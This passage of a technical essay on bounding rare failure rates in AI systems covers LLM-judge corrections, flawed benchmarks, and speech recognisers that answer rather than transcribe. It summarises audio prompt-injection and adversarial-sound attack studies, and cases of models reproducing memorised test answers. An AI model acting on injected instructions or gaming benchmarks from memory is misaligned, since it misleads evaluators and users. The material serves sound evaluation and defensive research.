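The bound from a clean test holds only if the clips had no influence on the system. Training on the failed clips breaks this condition, but so does reading the failures to decide what new training examples to write, or choosing between two candidate fixes by their scores on the set. After any of these, the set can still show that a fix has failed, but a clean run is no longer a random test of the new system, so the formula doesn't apply.

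Speech recognition is an unusually clear example, because one popular test set has many errors in its reference transcripts. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-source speech recognisers on public recordings from the European Parliament. The models with the best scores were also the most likely to reproduce errors in the official transcripts, even though the audio contradicted them. A shorter account by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, reports that such models reproduced 18–30% of the errors.

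In one of the paper's examples, a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcript omits "Thank you", and so did six of the 11 models. The researchers then had a synthetic voice speak the same sentence, imitating a parliamentary speaker recorded after all the models were trained. Only one model still omitted the words, so at least five of the six could transcribe them but didn't when the recording came from the test set. This is a single clip, but the paper reports that the effect often weakened on new speakers in general.

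OpenAI found something similar in coding, where all the models it probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the software version that had introduced that parameter.

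The remedy is to hold back clips that nobody examines until the fix is final. Splitting a collection at random isn't enough if the same people speak in both parts. In one distributed version of the parliamentary set, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, and Lebryk and colleagues recommend splitting by speaker or date instead. If developers study failures from the held-back test, those clips become known failures, and the next bound requires new clips.

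### When the grader makes mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct outputs that it leaves unflagged. (Some papers on model judges count a correct answer as the "positive" result, which swaps the two.) If the true failure rate is p, the sensitivity is s and the specificity is c, the grader flags a share f of all outputs:

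f = s p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Say the dictation system's true failure rate is 0.01%, and a model judge grades the transcripts with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million transcripts, the average counts would be roughly these:

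| | Failures | Correct transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 0.108% of the transcripts, about eleven times the true rate, and 93% of its flags are false alarms. The correction gives (0.00108 − 0.001) / 0.799 = 0.01%, which is the true rate.

It does so only because the specificity in the example is known exactly. If the developers believed the specificity was 99.95%, they would get an estimate of 0.073%, more than seven times the true rate. If they believed it was 99.89%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring the specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000 correct transcripts labelled by hand. A random sample of that size would contain about ten failures, so the developers could estimate the failure rate directly from it,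 without the judge.

The correction works well for common failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, with 1,000 test items and 200 human-labelled items for calibration. Intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on real data about users' chatbot preferences, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

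Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than a direct test that uses the same number of human labels. By their formula, the judge in the dictation example does so only if the failure rate is above about 0.2%, twenty times the actual rate. None of the seven judges they examined on the chatbot data met the formula's condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

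Calibration sets used in practice are much too small to measure rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects GPT-5.4's judgments of whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. In its calibration set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%, and even the low end is more than sixty times a failure rate of 0.01%.

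*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test, with a stricter pass mark when the judge's error rates are uncertain. Its main example tests whether a model fails less than 25% of the time, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If the true failure rate were 0.01%, a random sample of 100 human-labelled outputs would contain no failures 99% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity could not be estimated from it.

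*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of a small calibration set by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. A version that also groups outputs by the judge's confidence had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative, with the largest gains when there were few labels. But the method accepts some bias to reduce variance, which suits a point estimate better than a safety bound.

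### When the judge's accuracy changes with the model

The Rogan-Gladen correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the outputs under test as it was on the calibration set. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using two models' answers to exam questions. The denominator of the correction, s + c − 1, measures how informative a judge is, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a value of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, which was not clearly better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with one model's calibration can be worse than leaving them uncorrected. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, this shared correction put the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

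Fixing a system also changes the model that the developers calibrated the judge on, and the judge may well be less sensitive to the failures that remain. For example, the old system might have failed on 1% of clips, with the judge missing a fifth of those failures because they were a kind it could never recognise. If the developers use this judge to find failures and train away every one it finds, 0.2% of clips still fail, and the judge's sensitivity to those failures is zero. It would flag nothing, so the fix would look completely successful. It seems wise to use a different grader for the final test from the one that guided the fix.

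### Checking flagged and unflagged outputs

A person can remove the false alarms by checking every flag. In the example, that means checking 1,080 transcripts instead of a million. If the person makes no mistakes, the developers will have 80 confirmed failures and no false alarms, but they will miss the other 20 failures, which are among the 998,920 transcripts that nobody has read.

To look for failures the judge missed, the developers could check a random sample of unflagged transcripts by hand. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, the rule of three bounds the rate of missed failures at 0.1%. The actual rate is 0.002%, so they would find no failures in about 94% of such samples, but the bound is fifty times too high. They would get the same bound from 3,000 failure-free transcripts drawn from the whole million, flagged or not. The judge makes failures much easier to find, but it doesn't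 reduce the number of transcripts the developers must read to rule them out. Bounding the missed rate at 0.01% would take about 30,000 unflagged transcripts with no failures.

Running known failures through the judge takes less work. If the judge flags 80 out of 100, its sensitivity is at least about 72% with 95% confidence. The 80 confirmed failures would then imply at most about 111 in total, or 0.011%, before allowing for chance variation in the 80. This bound is far tighter than 0.1%, but it assumes that the missed failures are as easy to recognise as the known ones.

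Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent whose automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a measured sensitivity of zero and no false alarms, the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. In a corpus of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the notes had no effect on the gate, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Developers therefore need to measure the sensitivity of the whole grading process, from the judge's comments to the final count.

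In the same study, the judge was better at detecting faults visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language, than those that required comparing several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. The samples are small and come from one company's product, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but they are still a good reason not to rely on a single sensitivity figure. People also raise false alarms. In a later batch, reviewers reported 147 suspected issues, and a second check designed to refute them confirmed only 85.

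A study outside AI testing treats the two groups separately for similar reasons. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a text search to flag a fraction of a percent of police car crash reports, then a model to find mentions of pregnancy. It corrects for the model's errors only within the flagged reports, because the share of positives in the whole collection is too close to zero for the correction to be stable. For the unflagged reports, it relies on a large random sample. This amounts to a stratified estimate, with reports grouped by whether they were flagged, and it suits rare failures in AI systems equally well.

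### Faulty answer keys

Many test sets use an answer key or a program that checks the output instead of a judge, and these graders also make errors. Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty questions in samples from 15 popular benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. One arithmetic question was how many bags of cookies there are. The problem text gives the number as 14, but the answer key gives it as 2.

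On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, models made an average of 10.1 errors on the original sample of 300 questions and 5.2 after the cleaning. On SVAMP, an easier set, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3. Bad questions caused about half of the errors on GSM8K, and the rest were real failures that the noise had hidden. Many researchers had assumed that the last few errors on such tests were due to bad questions. The share caused by bad questions ranged from none on two logic sets generated by programs to over 90% on one set of simple equations. An answer key with even 1 wrong answer in 100 is useless for measuring a failure rate of 0.01% unless somebody checks each apparent failure.

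Test sets can contain grading errors even after expert review. Three software experts examined each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the problem description. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so bad tests could account for much of the gap between that and a perfect score.

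This audit started from problems that a model had failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct code but poor at finding tests that accept wrong code, which is the more dangerous error when bounding a failure rate. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers both kinds of error. It examines SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents gave that verdict on only 4.1%.

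The closer review did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals could be too low. If engineers had also reviewed a random 60 of those tasks and found them all sound, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the 445 were broken.

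## Speech and language systems that act on what they should transcribe or translate

The failure in the dictation example also occurs in real products and research systems. Many recent speech recognisers and translation systems contain a large language model already trained to follow instructions. Such a model sometimes responds to the words it receives instead of transcribing or translating them. Several studies measure forms of this failure, but few report the counts needed to bound the failure rate that remains after a fix.

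### How the failure arises

A traditional speech recogniser learns a single mapping from sound to text and cannot receive instructions. *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from IBM that instead build the recogniser on a language model. An encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and an adapter converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for written words. The software inserts them into a written prompt, such as a request to transcribe the speech, and the language model produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

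The model receives the task and the content in one stream, and only its training leads it to treat one part as an instruction and the rest as content. If that training fails on a clip, the result depends on what the speaker said. The model may answer a question, follow a command such as "translate this into French", complete a familiar quotation or correct a grammatical slip. It may also write the words in the wrong language. The same errors can occur in translation, where the content is usually text.

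IBM's design partly separates transcribing from replying. The first call to the model transcribes the speech. If the user wants a reply, a second call can pass the transcript to the same language model without the speech adaptations. But the first call also uses a language model that can follow instructions, so the separation doesn't guarantee a faithful transcript.

### Training a recogniser to ignore instructions

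The obvious fix is to train the model only to transcribe. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report*, did this for two open recognisers they built on Qwen3-Omni, a general model for sound, images and text. They trained the recognisers not to follow natural-language instructions in the prompt, to reduce both the effect of injected instructions and mistakes in following legitimate ones. The models also write in a fixed format, giving the name of the language and then the transcript.

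The evaluation covers accuracy on public and internal recordings, singing, live transcription, timestamps and language identification. It does not report how often the models still follow an instruction, so a bound cannot be calculated from it. It is also unclear whether the training covered spoken as well as written instructions. The models still use text in the system prompt as background knowledge, so a test would also have to cover instructions placed there.

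The published accuracy figures are not enough to work out how often a model answers speech it should transcribe. The usual measure is the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The larger model has a word error rate of 1.63% on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a public collection of read audiobooks. If it answered 1 clip in 1,000, and each answer was about as long as the question, those answers would add only about 0.1 percentage points. The larger and smaller models differ by almost five times that on the same recordings.

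Some indirect evidence suggests that narrow training suppresses answers. In *SpeechMapper*, Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu (2026) connected a speech encoder to existing language models and adapted the connection with a short round of training on transcription. They varied the weight of a second training objective, which keeps the speech vectors close to the corresponding text vectors, and asked the resulting systems questions about 50 spoken passages. When the second objective had too little weight, the systems transcribed the passage even though the prompt asked for an answer. If all 50 outputs of one such system were transcripts, then with 95% confidence it answers at most 5.8% of the time. This result is encouraging for dictation, but the bound is far too loose for a product that should answer fewer than 1 question in 1,000.

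The same narrow training can cause the opposite failure, in which a model asked to translate English speech leaves it in English. When Mohapatra and colleagues asked their Llama-based systems to translate English speech, the version trained on transcription alone produced English in 31.5% of outputs, against 2.3% for the version trained on both objectives. For English-to-Italian translation of parliamentary speeches, the figures were 60.8% and 0.7%. A team that uses one model for both dictation and translation should therefore retest translation after training the model to ignore instructions.

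Saon and colleagues at IBM came closer to testing this failure directly. They paired harmful written instructions with clips of faint noise, and later with clips of real speech. They report that the model "invariably" repeated the instruction word for word without carrying it out, and that when the clip contained speech, it then transcribed the speech accurately. They don't give the number of trials, so readers can't calculate a bound on the failure rate.

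Their result also depends on what counts as a failure. They were testing safety, and a model that repeats a harmful instruction has not acted on it. In dictation, a transcript that begins with words nobody spoke is wrong, so a dictation grader would have counted every one of these outputs as a failure.

### Measuring transcripts in the wrong language

The most detailed published measurements concern the language of the transcript. *Are you speaking my languages?* (Kim, Joshi and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines the *language adherence violation rate* as the share of recordings for which the output contains a language absent from the recording.

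Software often can't tell which language a short text is in. "Ja", for example, is a word in more than ten languages. The researchers therefore check the characters in each transcript. For German, the allowed letters are a to z, ä, ö, ü and ß, so "Danke sçhön" is a violation because of the ç, but "Thank uoy" is not. The check ignores digits and basic punctuation, but a single letter outside the allowed set makes the whole transcript a violation.

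This grader takes few resources to run and gives repeatable results, but it misses large classes of error. The researchers always allow the letters a to z because English names are common everywhere, so the grader would pass a model that translated a Korean question into English or answered it in English. It would also pass a dictation system that answered every English question in English. False alarms are rare, but a correct English transcript that includes "Beyoncé" counts as a violation. The researchers acknowledge that the measure would miss an output consisting only of "hello", and they recommend reporting the word error rate alongside it.

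They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and now fairly old Google model, after tuning it for transcription. The main test sets contain real queries to an AI agent: 1,760 in English, 3,152 in French, 2,784 in Hindi and 6,448 in Korean. Three more sets, of about 10,000 clips each, mix English with one of the other languages and use synthetic voices. They also had 1,500 one-word English clips and 3,000 one-word Korean clips, which are difficult because they give the model little context.

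A product often has some idea of which language to expect, for example from the user's settings, and can pass it to the model as a hint. The study compares four conditions: a correct hint, a misleading one (such as Japanese for a Korean speaker), both together, and none. It also compares three ways of making the model use hints sensibly:

- *Zero-shot prompting* changes only the instruction. The chosen wording tells the model that the speech may contain a mix of the hinted languages and others.
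- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model further on prompts with right, wrong, mixed and missing hints.
- *Chain-of-thought* training makes the model name the language before it transcribes.

The violation rates on single-language queries were as follows. Japanese comes from the study's appendix, with Korean as the misleading hint.

| Language | Method | Correct hint | Misleading hint | Both | No hint |
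|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Zero-shot | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| | Chain-of-thought | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| French | Zero-shot | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| | Chain-of-thought | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
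| | Chain-of-thought | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Korean | Zero-shot | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| | Chain-of-thought | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Japanese | Zero-shot | 1.7% | 40.8% | 14.0% | 6.7% |
| | Fine-tuning | 6.0% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| | Chain-of-thought | 4.6% | 15.5% | 8.5% | 6.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the prompt alone works as well as either kind of training, and that a correct hint matters most. The first conclusion is reasonable when the hint is correct, but when the hint was wrong, training reduced the violation rate by at least half in Korean, Hindi and Japanese. On clips that mix Korean and English, the violation rate with a misleading hint was 6.1% for the prompt alone, 2.2% after fine-tuning and 0.9% with chain-of-thought.

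Which method has the lowest average rate therefore depends on how often the hints are wrong. If every Korean query comes with one hint, the prompt alone gives the lower average when fewer than about 8% of hints are wrong, and chain-of-thought does when more are. For Japanese the crossover is at about 10%. Both figures are rough because they come from rounded rates, but the product team can measure the share of wrong hints separately.

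A fix can lower the measured failure rate while making the transcripts worse. When the prompt had no hint, chain-of-thought training halved violations in Hindi, from 0.6% to 0.3%, but the word error rate rose from 11.4% to 29.1%. The researchers think the model partly lost its ability to handle prompts without a hint, since these made up only a tenth of the new training data.

The French results require similar caution. A misleading hint that the language was Spanish led to fewer violations than no hint (1.2% against 2.2%) but a higher word error rate (12.4% against 10.6%). One likely explanation is that the model wrote some of the French as Spanish, using letters that the grader allows. The same pattern appears in German and Portuguese, where the misleading language also shares most of its alphabet with the correct one.

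Small changes in training could have large effects. In three of the fine-tuning runs, 40% of the prompts had a correct hint, 10% had none, and the remaining 50% were split in different proportions between misleading hints and both hints. On one-word English clips with a misleading hint, the violation rate was 3.1% for a split of 25 to 25, 23.6% for 30 to 20, and 3.0% for 35 to 15. There is no obvious reason for the middle split to be so much worse, and chance variation in 1,500 clips can't explain it. The difference probably comes from the training runs themselves. A bound measured on one trained version shouldn't be applied to the next, even if the training setup hardly changed.

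### What a printed 0.0% can support

The researchers compared three styles of prompt on the one-word clips. Style 1 tells the model to transcribe *in* the hinted languages, style 2 describes the speaker as someone who knows them, and style 3 is the looser wording they chose.

| Prompt | English, correct | English, misleading | English, both | Korean, correct | Korean, misleading | Korean, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
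| Style 1 | 1.7% | 22.5% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Style 2 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Style 3 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

With a correct hint, every style has a violation rate of 0.0% on the 3,000 Korean clips. Each style therefore had zero or one violation, since one in 3,000 (0.03%) rounds to 0.0% and two would round to 0.1%. The exact 95% upper bound is 0.10% for zero violations and 0.16% for one. Because the count isn't reported, the safe bound is 0.16%.

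With a misleading hint, the chosen prompt fails on 3.3% of the same clips, or about 99. The 95% interval is about 2.7% to 4.0%, so the rate is about twenty times the bound for the correct hint, even though the speech and the model were the same in both tests. If a product's developers tested only with correct language settings, their bound would not apply to a customer who borrows a phone set to another language.

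Even with correct hints, the bound from the one-word clips doesn't extend to ordinary queries. The same model and prompt had violations on 0.4% of the 6,448 longer Korean queries, which is at least 23 queries after allowing for rounding. The lower confidence bound on that rate is about 0.24%, which is above the upper bound for the one-word clips. The one-word set was meant to be harder, but it had the lower violation rate in this condition. Length may explain part of the difference, because a longer transcript has more characters that could be wrong.

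The researchers also used the one-word clips to choose the prompt, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. This probably matters little for the 0.0%, since all three styles scored the same. It matters more for the 3.3%, which was the lowest of the three results with a misleading hint and may partly reflect luck. The Hindi queries are a cleaner example because the researchers didn't use them to choose the prompt. The rate of 0.0% on 2,784 clips again means zero or one violation, with an upper bound of 0.11% or 0.17% respectively. With a misleading hint, the rate was 1.1%.

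### Repeating a text exactly

A test without audio can isolate the errors that come from the language model. Mohapatra and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the correct transcripts of LibriSpeech's clean test set and told it to repeat each one once, without correcting it or adding anything. They had tuned the prompt's wording on the same transcripts. The overall word error rate was 0.1%, but it was above 200% on nine sentences. In those cases the model had corrected the text or continued it, for example by completing a passage from the Bible.

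In one example of this behaviour, the speaker begins with "paul an apostle not of men et cetera", deliberately cutting the quotation short. The model's output replaces "et cetera" with the rest of the verse, which the model had learned in training.

The observed rate is 9 in the test set's 2,620 sentences, or 0.34%, with a 95% interval from 0.16% to 0.65%. The researchers had tuned the prompt on these sentences, so the rate on new audiobook passages may well be higher. It could be lower in everyday dictation, because people seldom dictate scripture. Testing quotations separately seems sensible for a product used by clergy or literature students.

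The nine failures can't be due to mishearing, because the test used no audio. Such a test also takes little effort, since a team can run tens of thousands of sentences through the language model and compare each output with its input automatically. A test with no failures would be only partial evidence about the complete system, because speech vectors are noisier than text and may be easier to misread as an instruction.

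Flagging outputs with a word error rate above 200% is useful, but it doesn't identify the cause. Mohapatra and colleagues also found that speech input sometimes made the model repeat a phrase until it reached the output limit. One output was just "her sister" repeated, with a word error rate of 1,367%. Somebody has to read the flagged outputs to separate completed quotations from loops like this one. The 200% threshold also misses the main failure in the dictation example, because a short answer to a long question has a word error rate of only about 100%.

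### Competing instructions in the recording

The tests described so far used speech that nobody had designed to mislead the system. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tests models on recordings that contain a competing request. In its most relevant test, the user asks a written question about a recorded statement, and the recording also contains a different, spoken question. The attack succeeds if the model responds to the spoken question instead of the user's.

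The study reports the share of attacks that failed. The table shows the share that succeeded, with and without a system prompt that told the model to keep to the user's request.

| Model | Attack success, no protective prompt | Attack success, protective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 90% | 68% |
| Salmonn-7B | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 8% | 2% |
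| Phi-4-multimodal | 6% | 4% |

These are general audio assistants, which people often want to answer spoken questions, so the rates don't carry over to a dedicated recogniser. They do show behaviour that developers may have to train out when they build a recogniser from such a model, and that a written warning does little to prevent in some models. Hou and colleagues found that models better at following instructions tended to resist these attacks less well. That is plausible, but with only five models the trend could easily be chance.

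The low success rates are uncertain because the study does not make clear how many question-and-answer pairs they are based on. It generated 10,000 pairs per task and describes selecting 100 of them for evaluation. If the rates are based on 100 pairs, the 2% for Qwen-omni-turbo has an interval from 0.2% to 7.0%, and the fall from 8% to 2% could be chance (p ≈ 0.10). If they are based on 10,000, the interval is about 1.7% to 2.3%.

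The language model used to judge the outputs adds a larger uncertainty. For Qwen-omni-turbo, its labels matched those of human volunteers on 87% of pairs, averaged over several versions of the test. If the same agreement held in the condition with 2% attack success, the judge and the volunteers would disagree on 13% of pairs. The judge flagged only 2% of pairs as successful attacks, so false alarms could account for at most 2 percentage points of that disagreement. At least 11 points would be successful attacks that the judge missed.

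*A Test Suite of Prompt Injection Attacks for LLM-based Machine Translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) tests whether translation systems answer questions in the source text instead of translating them. The outputs are relatively easy to grade, because a translated question should still be a question.

An attack doesn't need to contain words. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, put a fixed 3.2-second sound in front of English recordings and asked Qwen2-Audio to translate them into French. They had used the model's weights to optimise the sound so that the model would transcribe instead. A language detector assigned the outputs an average probability of 96% of being English and at most 0.8% of being French. Measured against the correct English transcripts, the outputs had a word error rate of 6.3% or 7.2%, depending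 on how the researchers had trained the attack, which is close to the 5.2% the model achieved when asked to transcribe.

With the same request for French but no attack, the average probability that the output was English was already 17.5%. With a request for Chinese, it was 32.0%. Much of this failure therefore occurs without an attacker, and reporting only the 96% would attribute all of it to the attack. These averages aren't quite failure rates, because the detector can be unsure about a single output, but they suggest that ordinary use deserves testing first.

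The same team also searched for sounds that make a model return an empty transcript. A 0.64-second sound emptied 0.0% of Qwen2-Audio's transcripts, while a 3.2-second sound emptied 99.9%. On IBM's Granite-Speech, the longer sound emptied 98.5% of transcripts when the model chose the most likely token at each step, but only 46.0% when it compared several candidate transcripts. A rate of 0.0% therefore applies only to the attack and settings tested, as in adversarial testing generally.

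### A test set for the dictation system

The developers in the running example can use these results to decide which clips to collect. The table shows one possible set of 27,000 clips, with the 95% upper bound for each group if it has zero failures or one failure. The last column gives the bounds for zero failures in every group if the developers want all eight bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

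| Group | Clips | Bound, no failures | Bound, one failure | All groups together, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random spoken questions from recent use | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Clips of one to three words | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Questions that begin with an assistant's name | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Commands that the speaker wants as text | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
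| Unfinished quotations and grammatical slips | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Questions with the wrong language setting | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Dictation with a second voice giving an instruction | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.51% |
| Questions followed by a spoken answer | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.51% |

Only the first group bounds the average failure rate on spoken questions in real use, so it is the largest. Even if no failures turned up in it, there could still be up to 3,000 a day among 10 million questions. The other groups show where failures concentrate. Their bounds apply to clips like those the team collected, so each clip should have its own script and, as far as possible, its own speaker. In the last group, a failure instead means that the system leaves out an answer the speaker gave.

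The developers can run the language-setting clips four times, with the correct setting, a wrong one, both and none. They should report the four results separately. The second voice should come before the dictation in some clips and after it in others, since Hou and colleagues found that the position of the injected speech often changed the result. The 20 clips that the old version answered belong in a separate check, with about 300 runs of each.

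At five seconds a clip, the set comes to 37.5 hours of audio. For the scripted groups, the team can automatically compare every transcript with its script. The random clips have no script, but a recogniser without a language model can provide a rough one. Saon and colleagues found that their speech encoder alone had a word error rate of 1.9% on clean audiobooks, against 1.5% for the complete system. On recordings uploaded by volunteers, the rates were 13.3% and 7.0%. The encoder alone is too inaccurate for a finished transcript, but accurate enough to show that "What time does the pharmacy close?" has turned into "It closes at six." A person can then listen to the clips for which the two systems' transcripts clearly differ. Before relying on this screen, the team should check that it catches the old version's 20 failures.

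The developers also need to decide beforehand how many failures they will accept. A system that fails on 1 clip in 10,000 in every group would handle all 27,000 clips without a failure only about 7% of the time. If the developers allow up to three failures among the random questions, the bound for that group rises to 0.08%, and the same system would stay within the three-failure limit 98% of the time.

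## Sampling where failures are common

Almost all the clips in a random test contain questions that the system handles correctly. If the dictation system fails on 1 question in 10,000, the developers have to grade about 10,000 transcripts for every failure they see. With *importance sampling*, testers draw the test from a different distribution, meant to make failures more common, and then correct for the change. They can estimate a low rate with far fewer samples this way, but only if the new distribution favors the questions that the system actually gets wrong.

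### The estimator

Write P(x) for the probability of input x in the deployment distribution. The average rate is then

p = Σ P(x) p(x), summing over all inputs

Now take a second distribution Q, called the *proposal*, and multiply and divide by Q(x):

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × p(x)

This is an average over inputs drawn from Q, in which each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The testers therefore draw n inputs from Q, run each one once and compute

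estimate = (1/n) Σ f_i P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

where f_i is 1 if the i-th run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the *weight*. If Q makes an input 50 times as common as it is in use, a failure on that input gets a weight of 1/50. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every input that could fail in use. Its variance is

[Σ P(x)² p(x)/Q(x) − p²] / n

Suppose every input either always fails or never does. The variance is then zero if Q(x) = P(x)p(x)/p, which is the deployment distribution restricted to the inputs that fail. Every draw would fail and have weight p, so a single draw would reveal p. Nobody can use this proposal, because it requires knowing p and all the failing inputs, but practical methods try to approximate it. If inputs fail only some of the time, the best proposal is proportional to P(x)√p(x). For rare failures, this matches Neyman allocation.

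### A two-group example

Take again the 1% of spoken questions that are addressed to a voice assistant, and suppose that they fail 2% of the time and ordinary questions never do. The average rate is 0.02%. The developers draw 2,000 clips, picking an addressed question half the time, and typically get this result:

| Group | Share of use | Share of sample | Weight | Clips | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
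| Addressed | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 20 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.02%, with a standard error of 0.0044 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 0.011% to 0.029%. A random test would need about 101,000 clips to get the same standard error. Drawing only addressed questions would halve the variance again, so that design may look better.

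### Failures that the proposal misses

Now suppose that ordinary questions do fail, at a rate of 0.05%. The true average is then about 0.07%, and most failures happen on ordinary questions. If the developers draw 2,000 addressed questions and nothing else, they will see about 40 failures and report 0.02%, with an interval from 0.014% to 0.026%, which is far below the true rate. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, and the developers could not detect the mistake from their data.

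The half-and-half design includes only about 1,000 ordinary questions. In 61% of such tests, none of them produces a failure, and the developers again report about 0.02% with a small error bar. In most of the other tests, exactly one does, and its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.12%. The average over many tests is the correct 0.07%, but hardly any single test gives an estimate close to that.

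With these failure rates, the half-and-half design also no longer saves any clips, because its variance is about 40% higher than that of a random test of the same size. Even the best split, with 6% of the sample from addressed questions, would reduce the number of clips needed by only a fifth. Importance sampling saves many samples when failures are concentrated in a small part of the distribution and the testers know which part.

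A partial remedy is *defensive sampling*, in which the testers draw from the original distribution P with probability λ and from Q otherwise. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so the estimate is never much less precise than one from a random test of λn inputs. For failures that Q doesn't reach, however, it is hardly more precise. If none of them turn up, the rule of three bounds their rate at about 3/(λn). With 2,000 clips and λ = 0.1, this is 1.5%, ten times the bound from a random test of 2,000 clips. The technique is therefore a poor way to get an upper bound unless the testers have other reasons to believe they know where the failures are.

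Lower bounds are safer because weights are never negative, so failures that Q misses can only lower the average estimate. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative exceeds 20 times its mean at most 5% of the time. The true rate is therefore at least a twentieth of the estimate, with 95% confidence, whatever Q missed. This bound is crude, but it doesn't rely on the error bar. For an estimate of 0.02%, it is 0.001%.

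### Learning where arithmetic failures lie

In the study of arithmetic problems by Kim and colleagues, a program learned the proposal from the failures it found. Each problem is a template in which every allowed value of a blank is equally likely, so the researchers know P exactly. A failure is a wrong majority vote. The procedure, called the *cross-entropy method*, has five steps:

1. Start with a proposal that gives every value of every blank the same probability.
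2. Draw between 500 and 100,000 problems from the proposal, run the model and keep the problems it fails.
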